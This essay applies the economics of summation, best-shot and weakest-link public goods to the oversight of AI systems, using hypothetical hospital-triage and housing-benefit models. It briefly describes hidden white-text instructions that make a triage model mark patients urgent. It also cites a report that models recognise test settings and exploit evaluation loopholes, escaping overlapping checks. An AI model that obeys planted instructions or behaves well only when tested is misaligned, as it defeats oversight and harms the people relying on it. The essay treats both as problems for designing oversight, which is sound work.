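# Weakest-link, best-shot and summation structures in the oversight of AI

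## Three ways in which separate checks combine

Oversight of an AI-driven system means finding faults in it and getting them corrected. Several parties usually share this work. The developer tests the system before selling it, the buyer may test it again, daily users notice odd results, and a regulator or outside auditor occasionally examines it. How well these efforts protect the public depends partly on how they combine. Since 1983 economists have sorted such combinations into three basic kinds, in which the result equals the sum of the efforts, the largest single effort or the smallest. They first applied this classification to problems such as flood defence, and later to military alliances, epidemics and computer networks. Little published work applies it to the oversight of AI, so using it there mostly means reasoning by analogy.

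In a hypothetical example, twelve hospitals share one waiting list, and an AI model orders it by reading referral letters and scoring each patient's urgency. The system has three faults.

The model reads only the first two pages of a letter, so patients with long letters get the wrong score. All twelve hospitals have the same fault. An engineer who knows where to look can find it in an afternoon, and once she demonstrates it, the developer can fix it for every hospital. Eleven weaker audits that miss the fault add nothing to hers, and neither does a second audit that finds it again.

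The model also scores patients with one rare disease slightly too low. No single letter proves this, because any one score might be off for many reasons, and a hospital sees only about four such patients a year. If clinicians at all twelve hospitals report the scores that look wrong to them, each report adds about the same amount of evidence, and a pattern begins to show across about 48 cases a year.

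Finally, the model follows instructions hidden in letters. Someone can use white text on a white page to make it mark a patient as urgent, which pushes everyone else down the shared list. Each hospital screens the letters it receives. People who want to jump the queue will learn which hospital screens least and send their letters there, so patients at all twelve hospitals get only the protection that this hospital's screening provides.

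### The terms

A check is one person, organisation or tool examining a system or its output for faults. A route is one way in which a fault can reach the people it harms; in the hidden-text case each hospital's intake desk is a route. The aggregation rule (economists also say "aggregation technology" or "social composition function") is the way in which separate efforts combine into the total supplied. Write *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on for the efforts and *X* for the total. The three basic rules are then:

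- Summation: *X* = *x*₁ + *x*₂ + … + *x*ₙ
- Best-shot: *X* = max(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ)
- Weakest-link: *X* = min(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ)

Suppose three of the hospitals spend 2, 5 and 9 hours a week on checking. Hours here stand for anything that improves a check, including skill. The table shows the total under each rule before and after one hospital adds an hour.

| Rule | Total | Extra hour at the 2-hour hospital | Extra hour at the 5-hour hospital | Extra hour at the 9-hour hospital |
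|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summation | 16 | 17 | 17 | 17 |
| Best-shot | 9 | 9 | 9 | 10 |
| Weakest-link | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 |

Usually no single party pays for every check and enjoys every benefit, so combining checks is not only a matter of engineering. A corrected fault tends to be a public good, meaning that everyone benefits from it whether or not they paid, and one party's use leaves no less for others. When the developer repairs the two-page error, the hospital that hired the engineer gains no more than each of the eleven that did not. Each hospital therefore has a reason to wait for another to act. Economists call it free riding when a party contributes little because it benefits anyway from what others contribute.

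Some oversight is not a public good. A hospital can keep an audit report to itself, and an auditor who spends a day at one hospital cannot spend it at another. Caparrós and Finus, in *Coalition Formation to Provide Public Goods under Weakest-link Technology*, name three features that determine how far people undersupply a public good. Two are standard: whether anyone can exclude others from the benefit, and whether one person's use leaves less for others. The third, the aggregation rule, received attention much later.

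People undersupply effort when they voluntarily provide less than the social optimum, and the shortfall is the difference between the two. The voluntary outcome is a Nash equilibrium, in which nobody gains by changing only their own effort. The social optimum is the level of effort that maximises everyone's benefits minus everyone's costs.

### Dykes and city walls

Economists traditionally assumed that the available amount of a public good was the sum of what people contributed. Hirshleifer's *From weakest-link to best-shot* (1983) treated the sum as one possibility among many. His main example, retold in Brooks's *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods*, is a low-lying island called Anarchia, where each islander builds a dyke along his own stretch of coast. Water coming over the lowest dyke floods the whole island, so the height of that dyke determines everyone's protection.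 Hirshleifer expected the weakest-link rule wherever each person in effect has a veto over the total, like a link in a chain. He expected best-shot where the community seeks a single prize of overwhelming importance that any one person's effort might win.

His central claim was that the rule changes how much people free ride. He found the shortfall considerably smaller under weakest-link than under summation, and larger under best-shot. He used this to explain why people behave so unselfishly in disasters. When survival may depend on each person doing his duty, the community is close to a weakest-link situation, and shirkers gain very little.

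A two-person game that Brooks reproduces from a later textbook illustrates the reasoning. Each player gives up 1 by contributing, and each receives 2 only if both contribute. If one player contributes, the other would save 1 but lose 2 by holding back, so there is nothing to gain from free riding. But if one player holds back, the other loses 1 by contributing, so two players who expect the worst of each other will both do nothing. Under a best-shot rule with the same numbers, one contribution is enough to give both players 2. The contributor ends up with 1 and the other player, who free rides completely, with 2, so each would rather be the free rider. This does no harm as long as one of them contributes, since a second contribution would be wasted. The harm comes when both wait, or when effort can vary and the lone contributor does only as much as suits her, ignoring what more would be worth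 to everyone else.

Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) tested the ranking in the laboratory. Subjects' behaviour strongly confirmed the predictions under all three rules when they moved one after another, but they made only partial progress towards the theoretical ideal when they had to choose simultaneously. The ranking does not always hold, since best-shot and summation produce the same shortfall under the assumptions the economist Hal Varian used to model the reliability of computer systems. Neither the theory nor the experiments concerned AI.

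Brooks objects more fundamentally that Anarchia is a poor example of the weakest-link rule. An islander can build a dyke around all of his land, including the side that faces his neighbour, and stay dry whatever the neighbour does. The lowest dyke then no longer decides whether everyone stays dry. Brooks considers a square island split between two owners. If one owner encloses his own land and the other then closes off the rest of the coast, they build five side-lengths of dyke, where a joint dyke around the island would take four. There is still a case for acting together, but the benefit is a shorter dyke rather than protection from the laziest builder. The same objection applies to the waiting list. If a careful hospital could rescreen every letter that reaches the shared list, the laxest intake desk would no longer be decisive, and the remaining problem would be duplicated work.

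Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, illustrates all three rules with the defences of a city. Under summation, the city has a single wall whose strength depends on the combined labour of the builders. Under weakest-link, the wall varies in height and the attackers come over at the lowest point. Under best-shot, there are several walls and only the highest one matters. The clinicians' reports on the rare disease resemble the first case, the screening of letters the second and the hunt for the two-page error the third. Varian had programmers and system administrators in mind, and their work is much closer to AI oversight than the island example is. He also notes that many real systems mix the three cases, as the hospitals' system does.

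### Rules in between

Few real tasks fit a pure rule exactly, and economists have defined intermediate rules. Under a weighted sum, every effort counts but some count for more. The standard example, given in Caparrós and Finus, is acid rain, where the value of one country's emission cuts to another depends on the wind. Under a better-shot rule, the largest effort counts most but smaller ones still add something, as when a second, weaker auditor catches a fault that the first missed. Under a weaker-link rule, the smallest effort counts most but improvements elsewhere still help. For example, if queue-jumpers were often wrong about which hospital screens least, better screening at the other hospitals would also help.

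Hirshleifer (1985), in a correction to *From weakest-link to best-shot*, wrote down one family of rules that runs from summation to weakest-link. Rank the contributions from smallest to largest, give each a weight, and add them up:

*X* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ

This is summation if every weight is 1, and weakest-link if the smallest contribution has weight 1 and the rest have weight 0. With weights of 1, ½ and ¼, from the smallest contribution to the largest, the total for the three hospitals in the table would be 2 + 2.5 + 2.25 = 6.75, compared with 2 under weakest-link and 16 under summation. An extra hour would add something at every hospital, but four times as much at the laxest as at the most careful.

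*Weak links, good shots and other public good games* (Cornes and Hartley, 2007) treats weakest-link and best-shot as the extreme cases of weaker-link and better-shot. These intermediate rules may well be more common than the extremes. *Transnational public goods* (Arce and Sandler, 2001) finds them prevalent in problems that cross borders, and its examples include dyke building, which was the original example of the pure weakest-link rule. Sandler (2023), in slides for the United Nations, also lists a threshold rule, under which contributions achieve nothing until they reach some minimum. A regulator that opens an investigation only after its fiftieth complaint would create such a threshold.

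The rule depends on the particular task, so tasks in the same field can follow different rules. Caparrós and Finus give an example from biodiversity conservation. Protecting a species whose habitat covers several countries is a weakest-link task, but saving a species that can survive in any one of several areas is a best-shot task, because only one of those areas needs to be safe. In the hospitals' model, the rule likewise depends on which of the three faults is being considered.

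### The classification applied to AI safety

*Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) applies the classification to AI by name. The sixteen researchers who wrote it come from institutions that include the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Concordia AI in Beijing and Tsinghua University. They ask what follows if governments treat AI safety as a public good for the whole world, and they sort safety work under three headings.

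Blomquist and colleagues' example of summation, which they call "aggregate efforts", is the joint development of standards for assessing safety. They compare this with regulating the aerosol chemicals that damage the ozone layer, which needed both producing and consuming nations to take part. For the weakest link, they propose basic safety capabilities and monitoring systems in every jurisdiction where anyone develops or deploys AI, because unsafe development in one place could endanger people everywhere, much as a disease spreads between countries. For the single best shot, they suggest fundamental advances in formal verification (mathematical proof that a program does what its specification requires) or in robustness techniques, which keep a model's behaviour reliable when its inputs are unusual or hostile. Everyone would benefit from such an advance, whoever made it, so they would concentrate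 resources on the key technical problems and then ensure the solutions can spread.

These are sensible illustrations, though the first fits its category less neatly than it seems to. According to the same passage, developers may move to places with less burdensome rules. If they do, the most permissive country matters far more than an average one, and the task starts to look like a weaker-link problem. The example of shared standards probably contains two tasks: writing a good standard, to which many parties can contribute, and getting it observed, where one hold-out can undo much of the work.

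The headings also cover far more than oversight. Blomquist and colleagues define AI safety as the measures and mechanisms that aim to prevent accidents, misuse and other harmful consequences of AI systems. Monitoring systems and assessment standards directly help to find and correct faults. A breakthrough in robustness mostly prevents faults from arising, and the search for existing faults may not follow the same rule. They make the usual argument that companies and states will invest too little in safety because the costs are private and the benefits shared. But they offer the paper as groundwork for a research agenda, and they neither calculate a shortfall under any of the three headings nor estimate whether it is worse under one than another.

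### What the rule does to a budget

They do draw one practical conclusion, that a remedy should match the problem, which also applies to oversight. If a piece of safety work requires international coordination, effort aimed mainly at individual firms is a waste, and if single organisations can do the work alone, an international agreement about it is a waste too. Sandler (2006) reached a similar view from defence economics, finding that different aggregation rules have "profoundly different" implications for policy on alliances, counter-terrorism and the spread of weapons.

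How much a funder gains by buying more checking depends on how the checks combine and how the hours are split. Suppose a funder can buy nine more hours a week for the three hospitals with 2, 5 and 9 hours, and gives three to each to be fair. Under summation the total rises from 16 to 25, as it would with any other split. Under best-shot the even split raises the total from 9 to 12, whereas giving all nine hours to the strongest hospital would raise it to 18. Under weakest-link the even split raises the total from 2 to 5, whereas giving six hours to the weakest hospital and three to the middle one would raise it to 8. If the funder mistakes a weakest-link task for a best-shot one and gives all nine hours to the strongest hospital, the total stays at 2 and the patients on the shared list are no better protected than before.

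## How to tell which structure an oversight task has

Oversight tasks do not come with their aggregation rule attached, so a funder has to work it out from how a fault reaches people and what each check can see. Six questions, taken in this order, settle most cases:

1. What exactly is the fault?
2. By which routes can it reach the people it harms?
3. Which checks stand on each route?
4. Do the checks on a route find, and miss, the same faults?
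5. Do faults arrive at random, or does somebody steer them towards the least guarded route?
6. Who corrects the fault after somebody has found it?

The procedure is an inference from Varian's three rules, elementary probability, and methods that engineers developed for software and infrastructure. Almost none of that work concerned AI.

### The fault and its routes

Suppose a city uses an AI system to draft decisions on housing benefit. The system works out an amount from the application and supporting documents and drafts a letter, which staff review before it goes out. To tell whether oversight is a weakest-link task, the city has to pick one fault, because the system has many and they behave differently. It has to describe that fault precisely enough that two people would agree on whether a given letter has it. "The system sometimes counts a one-off payment, such as redundancy money, as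 monthly income, so that the family gets too little" is precise enough, but "The system is unfair to the self-employed" is too vague.

The description should also specify whether the fault is a single wrong letter or the habit that produces wrong letters. Suppose the system drafts 50 wrong letters in a month, and an auditor who never errs reads a random 5% of all letters. She has a 5% chance of catching any particular wrong letter, so her audit doesn't help most of the 50 families. But she has a 92% chance of catching at least one of the 50, and if one is enough for her to recognise the habit, the city can ask for a repair.

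The next step is to list the routes. Applications reach this city online, on paper and through advice charities that apply for their clients, and a different team reviews each kind. A list based on the existing checks will leave out the routes that have none. If nobody reads yearly renewals, for example, they are a fourth route with an effort of zero, and under a weakest-link rule the total is then zero however careful the three teams are. The Hoover Institution's report on quantitative risk analysis recommends starting from a complete set of known failure scenarios, or at least of classes of them. It also criticizes the usual qualitative methods for not treating the dependencies among risks systematically. The fourth question covers those dependencies.

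A check belongs on a route only if it could detect this particular fault there. A program that polishes the tone of every letter doesn't qualify, even though it examines letters on every route, because it can't detect a misread payment.

### Several checks on one route

Suppose a check with effort *x* behind it catches a fault with probability 1 − e^(−*x*), where e is about 2.718. With no effort it catches nothing, and each unit of effort catches 63% of the faults that would otherwise get through, so one unit catches 63% of faults and two units catch 86%. This formula is one convenient case of Varian's more general assumption that the chance of success rises with total effort and that each addition helps no more than the last.

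Now put three checks on the same route. If they are independent, then learning that one reviewer missed a fault tells you nothing about whether the next will miss it too. The fault escapes only if all three miss it, so the three chances of missing it multiply:

e^(−*x*₁) × e^(−*x*₂) × e^(−*x*₃) = e^(−(*x*₁ + *x*₂ + *x*₃))

Under the summation rule, only the sum of the efforts matters. Three independent reviews that each catch 60% of faults together miss 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 6.4%, of them.

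With full overlap, the strongest reviewer finds everything that the others find. A fault that gets past her gets past everyone, and the chance of that is e^(−max(*x*₁, *x*₂, *x*₃)). This is best-shot. Three fully overlapping reviews that each catch 60% miss 40%, just as one of them would have done alone. (The 60% is invented, but it is not outlandish for careful human readers. El-Emam and Laitenberger (1999), in *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors*, cite a literature review in which software inspections found 57% of defects on average.)

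Most real teams fall between these extremes. Suppose one fault in five is invisible to all three reviewers, perhaps because they use the same checklist, and each independently catches 75% of the rest. Each reviewer still catches 60% of all faults, so their individual records look the same as before. Together they miss 21%, and adding more reviewers with the same checklist would not bring that below 20%. A funder who knows only the three catch rates therefore cannot tell whether the team misses 6%, 21% or 40% of faults.

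AI reviewers can share blind spots too, and researchers have begun to measure how far they do. Another kind of blind spot may affect both human and automated checks. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns that models now more often distinguish test settings from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. The report does not discuss aggregation rules, but if a model behaves well whenever its situation looks like a test, the developer, a third-party evaluator and a government institute could all test it before release and miss the same problem. A check on the model's behaviour in actual use would overlap less with those tests than a fourth pre-release test would.

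Engineers call a system parallel if it works as long as one component works, like a pair of bridges across a river, and series if it works only when every component does, like a pipeline. *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Game Theory* (Hausken, 2002) combines this vocabulary with game theory by treating reliability as a public good that players provide through effort. Hausken found that series systems frequently correspond to a coordination game, in which each player is willing to contribute if the others do. Parallel systems frequently correspond to the games chicken and battle of the sexes, in which the players have to settle who gives way. Summation systems tend to be prisoner's dilemmas, in which each player does better by holding back, whatever the others do.

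How the teams argue may therefore offer a rough cross-check on the fourth and fifth questions. If they argue about whose turn it is to check, one good check is probably enough. If each promises to make its checks stricter once the others do, the task is probably closer to weakest-link.

A parallel system does not always follow the best-shot rule. *Protecting Complex Infrastructures Against Strategic Attackers* (Hausken 2007) describes the 2002 model as one in which each player chose between a component that never works, at no cost, and one that always works, at a fixed cost. A second component is useless if the first always works, so a parallel system in that model follows the best-shot rule. Reviewers are fallible, so if three of them work independently in the same parallel layout, each adds something and the rule is summation.

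### Chains of approval

Suppose a letter goes out only if a caseworker, a team leader and a lawyer all approve it. A faulty letter then goes out only if all three miss the fault, so this is not a weakest-link arrangement for catching faults, even though it looks like a chain and needs every signature.

If three independent reviewers each catch 60% of faulty letters, the chain lets 6.4% through. If one of them, the lawyer, gets bored and signs everything, the figure rises to 16%, whereas under a weakest-link rule it would rise to 100%.

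All three reviewers are needed only to release a correct letter, and each extra signature then adds another chance of a false alarm. Hausken makes a similar point about transport networks, where two links can be in series for a traveller who needs both and in parallel for one who can use either. The three signatures are likewise in series for a family waiting for a correct decision, because every reviewer must sign, and in parallel for a family the system is about to underpay, because any one reviewer can stop the letter.

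Two variations do change the answer. If the reviewers divide the letter between them, so that the caseworker checks income, the team leader checks rent and the lawyer checks the legal wording, each fault faces only one check, and the other two reviewers don't make up for a miss. If the team leader can overrule the caseworker, an objection has to convince both of them. When the caseworker spots 60% of faults and the team leader upholds 60% of those objections, the pair stops only 36% of faults, compared with the 60% the caseworker would stop alone.

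### Separate routes

Of the three teams, suppose the one for paper applications catches 60% of faults, the one for charities 90% and the one for online applications 99%. The share of faults the city catches overall then depends on how the faults are distributed across the three routes.

The system misreads redundancy payments more or less at random, and each wrong letter harms one family. If equal numbers of faults arrive by each route, the share that escapes is the average of 40%, 10% and 1%, which is 17%. If the numbers are unequal, it is a weighted average:

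share that escapes = *p*₁e^(−*x*₁) + *p*₂e^(−*x*₂) + *p*₃e^(−*x*₃)

Here *p*₁, *p*₂ and *p*₃ are the shares of all faults that arrive by each route.

Forged tenancy agreements differ because someone who knows the three teams will send the forgery on paper, and 40% of such forgeries succeed. In general, the share that escapes is e^(−min(*x*₁, *x*₂, *x*₃)). This structure is weakest-link, since the two better teams do nothing to reduce that share.

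Weakest-link reasoning also applies, with a small adjustment, where a single missed fault does all the damage. Suppose each route carries one fault that would publish the whole database of applicants. The city is safe only if the teams catch all three faults, which has a probability of 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.99, or 53%. This is lower than the catch rate of the worst team, so strictly speaking this is a weaker-link rule rather than a pure minimum. A little extra effort on paper applications does six times as much good as the same effort on charities' applications, and 66 times as much as on online ones.

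Applied to the same three checks, the formulas give very different results:

| Layout of the checks | Chance of an escape | With checks of 60%, 90% and 99% | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| One route, independent | e^(−(*x*₁ + *x*₂ + *x*₃)) | 0.04% | Summation |
| One route, full overlap | e^(−max(*x*₁, *x*₂, *x*₃)) | 1% | Best-shot |
| Separate routes, random faults | Weighted average of the e^(−*x*) | 17% | Weighted average |
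| Separate routes, steered faults | e^(−min(*x*₁, *x*₂, *x*₃)) | 40% | Weakest-link |
| Separate routes, a fault on each, one escape is enough | 1 − product of the catch rates | 47% | Weaker-link |

The laxest team should get the money first whether faults are random or steered, unless very few faults reach it. When faults are random, one more unit of effort on paper applications would cut the 17% by about 8 percentage points, while the same unit on online applications would cut it by 0.2 points. When faults are steered, spending on the other teams is worthless until the laxest has caught up, and the city's present position is much worse than the average suggests.

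Conventional reliability figures measure that average. In *Reviewing Game Theory and Risk and Reliability in Infrastructures and Networks*, Hausken, Welburn and Zhuang (2025) distinguish these figures from measures of survivability, the probability that a system continues to function under attack. They conclude that measures that assume passive failure are insufficient against intelligent adversaries.

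An attacker may not choose the least guarded route, because he weighs gains as well as risks. For series systems, Hausken advises the defender to make all targets equally attractive by the attacker's own valuation. Suppose a forged claim can yield at most £1,000 in total on paper or through a charity, but £50,000 in backdated rent online. The forger expects 40% of £1,000, or £400, on paper and 10% of £1,000, or £100, through a charity. Online he expects 1% of £50,000, or £500, so he goes online even though the checks there are strictest. The defender would therefore be wrong to aim for equal catch rates on all three routes.

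How hard the attacker will try also matters. Varian sketches a model in which the chance of failure depends on the attacker's effort minus the defender's. If defence is cheap relative to what the defender stands to lose, and attack is expensive relative to what the attacker stands to gain, the attacker gives up and the defender does just enough to deter him. If the reverse is true, the defender has to try as hard as he can. So a city's present level of checking may deter anyone from steering faults, but stop doing so when benefits rise or forgery gets cheaper.

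Steering also happens without malice. Advisers learn which form gets approved quickly and recommend it to everyone. A developer who adjusts a model until it passes the city's tests removes the faults those tests detect, so the faults that remain are disproportionately ones the tests miss. To find out whether faults are being steered, an overseer can tighten one check and watch the other routes. If bad claims decrease on paper and increase online, somebody is steering them. If they decrease on paper and nothing changes elsewhere, the faults were probably random, or the other routes were too well guarded to be worth trying.

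A single project can contain both weakest-link and summation structures. Anderson and Moore, in *The Economics of Information Security* (2006), observe that a program's correctness can depend on the most careless programmer, who introduces a vulnerability, whereas testing might depend on the sum of everyone's efforts. They conclude that software companies should hire more testers and fewer, but more competent, programmers. Each programmer's code is a separate route in for an attacker, so hiring another programmer adds another chance of getting a careless one, while another tester rechecks code that others have already examined.

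Anderson and Moore's advice about testers, however, assumes that the testers' work overlaps little. Ten testers who run the same tests find no more than one would, and the company would do better to hire a single person with a different approach. For an AI system, the people who correspond to the programmers might include whoever supplies training data, writes the instructions or connects the model to other software, though this extension is a guess that Anderson and Moore don't consider.

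The structure of a task also depends partly on how it is designed. In *Special versus general protection and attack of parallel and series components*, Hausken (2017) analyses attacks on two-component systems and finds that the defender prefers the parallel system and the attacker the series one. The city could move towards a parallel system by having all three teams review every letter. Each team would then have three times as many letters and could give each only a third of the effort. Even so, if the teams work independently and the formula holds, 7.4% of faults would escape whichever route they took, compared with 17% of random faults and 40% of steered ones under the present arrangement.

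### Measuring overlap

Much of this depends on how much the reviewers overlap, which a funder can rarely judge by looking at them. A method from biology can help. Biologists estimate how many deer live in a forest by catching some, marking and releasing them, and later catching a second batch. If many of the second batch carry marks, the population must be small. Software engineers borrowed this method, called capture-recapture, and replaced the two rounds of trapping with two inspectors.

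Suppose one auditor finds 20 faults in the benefits system, a second finds 15, and 12 of these are the same. The first auditor has found 12 of the second's 15, or 80%. If the two worked independently, and if all faults are equally easy to find, then 80% is a fair estimate of her catch rate for the whole system. Her 20 faults are therefore about 80% of the total, which makes 25. If the auditors share only 3 faults, the same reasoning gives her a catch rate of 20% and the system about 100 faults. The general formula, known as the Lincoln-Petersen estimate, is

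total = (first auditor's faults × second auditor's faults) ÷ shared faults

If both auditors found the same 12 faults, they have found 23 different faults between them and about 2 remain. If they have only 3 faults in common, they have found 32 different faults, but about 68 remain.

When the counts are small, one more or one fewer shared fault can change the formula's estimate a lot. The statistician Chapman's correction adds 1 to each of the three counts and subtracts 1 from the result. It leaves the first estimate at about 25 and lowers the second from 100 to 83. El-Emam and Laitenberger compared six estimators by simulating a thousand inspections for each of 48 combinations of inspector skill and fault difficulty. They recommend Chapman's for two inspectors.

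The formula estimates the number of faults by assuming that the auditors are independent, so it cannot be used to test whether they are. Twelve shared faults may mean that the system has 25 faults and the auditors work independently, or that it has 100 and the auditors have the same habits. To tell which, the city needs some outside knowledge of the total. If user reports eventually bring the known total to 100, independent auditors who found 20 and 15 faults should have shared about 20 × 15 ÷ 100, or 3. These auditors shared 12, so they overlap heavily and a third auditor of the same kind would add little.

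A third auditor of a different kind can supply part of that knowledge sooner. If she finds 30 faults, and the first auditor had found 9 of the 10 that the second had found but only 5 of the 20 that the second had missed, then the first two tend to succeed and fail together. The comparison covers only faults that the third auditor can see, but it doesn't require anyone to know the total number of faults.

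Shared blind spots make the estimate of the total too low. Suppose the reviewers with the common checklist from earlier examine a system with 100 faults, 20 of them invisible to everyone. If two of the reviewers find 60 faults each, including 45 that both find, the formula gives 80, which is the exact number of visible faults but omits the other 20.

The estimate can also be too low when none of the faults are invisible to the reviewers. If there are 100 faults, and each reviewer catches 90% of the 50 easy ones and 10% of the 50 hard ones, then two reviewers working independently will on average find 50 each, with 41 in common. The formula then gives an estimate of only 61 faults (50 × 50 ÷ 41), because both reviewers find mostly the same easy faults and a large overlap lowers the estimate.

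Studies of software inspection provide similar evidence. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) used the results of professionals at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center, who had read requirements documents with a known number of faults. The estimates tended to be too low, and no model was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors. *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections* (Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam) also reports that the method underestimates the remaining faults, because real software development does not fully meet its assumptions.

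The estimate can also be too high. Briand and colleagues note that inspectors find more faults in common when they collaborate and fewer when they specialise. If one auditor checks only income and the other only rent, they will find almost no faults in common, and the formula will greatly overestimate the total. Auditors should therefore check the same material and not share their lists until both have finished.

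El-Emam and Laitenberger are more optimistic about two inspectors, largely because they accept a less accurate estimate. An organisation often only has to decide whether to inspect again, and a biased estimate can still lead to the right decision. In their example, inspectors find 20 of 30 faults, and the organisation requires them to find at least 57%. An estimate that is 20% too low puts the total at 24 and the catch rate at 83% instead of 67%, but the document passes either way.

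If the inspectors had found only 15 of the 30 faults, the same bias would have made a true catch rate of 50% look like 63%, and a document that should have failed would have passed. For a system that can cut off a family's income, an estimate that many faults remain is therefore a good reason to search again, provided the auditors did not specialise. An estimate that few remain is a much weaker reason to stop.

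Another approach, proposed by the software engineer Mills in 1972, is to plant known faults and count how many the reviewers catch. If the city plants 20 wrong payments and a reviewer finds 16, her catch rate appears to be 80%. The city can also measure overlap directly, since it knows the total and can see whether reviewers miss the same items. However, Briand and colleagues report, citing earlier work on software reliability, that planted faults are hard to make realistic and may be much easier to find than natural ones. The person planting them is also limited to faults she can think of, which may well be the ones the reviewers already look for.

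### Finding and correcting

A fault that somebody finds but nobody corrects still harms people. Finding and correcting faults are stages in a series, so their success rates multiply. If the city's reviewers find 93.6% of faulty letters but staff correct only half of those before the letters go out, 47% of the affected families get the right amount. A fourth reviewer who catches 60% of faulty letters would raise this to 49%. Getting staff to correct 60% of the known faults would instead raise it to 56%, and might be cheaper.

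Organisations seem to neglect the second stage even where the first is routine. In the standard procedure for software inspections, as El-Emam and Laitenberger describe it, verifying at the end that the author has dealt with each problem is optional. They also cite a survey at Hewlett-Packard in which over half of respondents had never reinspected anything, and results from AT&T in which modules were not reinspected although the data indicated that they should be. These reinspections were searches for missed faults rather than checks on repairs, but an organisation that neither reinspects nor checks repairs has little idea of what its first inspection achieved.

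Correction can follow a different rule from discovery. Suppose 30 cities use the benefits system. One capable auditor anywhere can discover that it misreads redundancy payments, so a best-shot rule describes the search well. Only the developer can repair the model, and the cities can do no more than press for the repair. Then each city has to install the repaired version. Because the payments go wrong at random, each city that installs it protects its own residents, and the public benefit is a weighted average across the 30. If the repair instead closes a gap that forgers exploit, and they can apply in any city, the forgeries can continue until the last city installs it. If a funder paid only for the search, the losses would continue even after an auditor found the fault.

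The way people report a fault affects how quickly it gets fixed. Anderson and Moore describe a quantitative study by Arora and colleagues, who found that software companies fixed a vulnerability sooner once it was public. Attacks became more frequent, but people reported fewer vulnerabilities over time. So disclosure can improve the second stage, at least for ordinary software, though with more attacks in the meantime. An AI developer may take longer to fix a fault, since changing a model's behaviour can require retraining and can introduce new faults.

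Anderson and Moore also describe a dispute over whether correcting individual faults is worthwhile. Rescorla argued that in software with many hidden vulnerabilities, removing one makes little difference to an attacker's chance of finding another. Because attackers often work out their methods from patches, he saw a case against disclosure and frequent patching unless others were likely to rediscover the same vulnerability. Ozment then examined the FreeBSD operating system and found that people were likely to rediscover its vulnerabilities.

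The dispute is again about overlap, this time between the people who look for faults to correct them and the people who look for faults to exploit them. Each correction takes something away from the forger if both groups find the same faults, but if they search in different places, the city can correct many faults and still leave him with all the ones he had before.

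## How much oversight people supply unprompted

When nobody organises or pays for oversight, each party does as much of it as suits that party. Varian's model shows how much this is under each rule. A party gains *v* if somebody catches the fault, and it pays *c* for each unit of its own effort:

payoff = *v* × *P*(*F*) − *c* × own effort

Here *F* is the combined effort under whichever rule applies, and *P*(*F*) is the chance of catching the fault. The formula used for the benefits reviewers, *P* = 1 − e^(−*F*), gives numerical values for his results.

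Suppose ten cities use the same AI system to draft decisions on housing benefit, and the system has a fault. Catching the fault would be worth £10,000 to each city. A unit of effort costs £1,000 and gives a 63% chance of catching it. In thousands of pounds, *v* = 10 and *c* = 1.

### Summation

If the cities' reviewers work independently, their efforts add up. A city goes on checking for as long as a little more effort gains it more than the effort costs. A little more effort raises the chance of a catch by that amount times e^(−*F*), so the city stops when

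*v* × e^(−*F*) = *c*

Since e^(−*F*) is also the chance that everyone misses the fault, that chance settles at *c*/*v*, or 10%. Together, the cities put in 2.30 units of effort, at a cost of £2,300, and catch the fault 90% of the time.

Extra effort by one city helps all ten, so finding the optimum means counting its benefit ten times. The optimal chance of a miss is therefore *c*/(*nv*), where *n* is the number of parties. That is 1% here, so voluntary effort leaves ten times as many misses as the optimum, and in general *n* times as many. Reaching the optimum takes 4.61 units of effort, twice the voluntary amount, and would raise the cities' combined net gain from £87,700 to £94,400.

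Adding more cities doesn't change the 90%. Varian shows that with identical parties the voluntary total stays constant as the group grows, while the optimal total rises. The optimum is 95% for two cities, 99% for ten and 99.9% for a hundred. A system used by a hundred cities would therefore get no more checking than one used by a single city, even though a fault in it does a hundred times the damage.

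Identical cities could voluntarily divide the 2.30 units in any way. In Varian's model, unequal stakes allow only one division. If catching the fault is worth £20,000 to the largest city, that city continues until the chance of a miss is 5%. The other nine would have stopped at 10%, so they do nothing. The party with the highest ratio of benefit to cost does all the work, and everyone else free rides.

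This is a problem for a funder who wants to help the smaller cities do their share. If the funder buys one unit of checking for them, the largest city does one unit less and the total stays the same. Further spending catches more faults only after the funder has bought 3.0 units, which is all the checking the largest city was doing.

The party that does the checking may also not be the one that can do it most cheaply. Suppose the largest city has £50,000 at stake and pays £2,000 for a unit of effort because it hires consultants, while a small city has £10,000 at stake and pays £1,000. The large city has the higher ratio of stake to cost, 25 against 10, so it does all the checking, at twice the small city's price per unit. At the optimum, the small city would do all of it.

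### Weakest-link

Now suppose the ten cities pay benefits out of a shared fund, and a gang with forged documents applies wherever the checks are laxest. A city gains nothing by being stricter than the laxest city. If all ten are equally strict, a city that relaxes its checks reduces everyone's protection, including its own. Each city therefore matches the laxest one, up to the point where more effort would not be worthwhile even if every other city did the same. That point is again 2.30 units of effort, which gives a 90% chance of catching the gang.

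This time 90% is also the optimum. Raising the common standard benefits all ten cities, but all ten also have to pay for it, so the number of cities cancels out. Varian shows that when the parties are identical, the best voluntary outcome is optimal however many there are. He also notes that the optimal chance of success is lower under weakest-link than under summation, because every party has to make the effort. Here the cities spend a total of £23,000 to catch 90% of forgeries.

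However, 90% is only the best of many voluntary outcomes. If all cities make the same effort, at any level from 0 to 2.30, no city has a reason to change, because none can raise the total alone and none wants to lower it.

| Effort by every city | Chance of a catch | Net gain for each city |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | £0 |
| 0.5 | 39% | £3,400 |
| 1 | 63% | £5,300 |
| 2 | 86% | £6,600 |
| 2.30 | 90% | £6,700 |

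Cornes and Hartley prove that the possible outcomes range from zero up to the lowest level that any party would choose for itself. Varian and Hirshleifer both regard the top of this range as the likely outcome, since everyone prefers it, but Cornes and Hartley note that experiments have not supported the assumption that people settle there.

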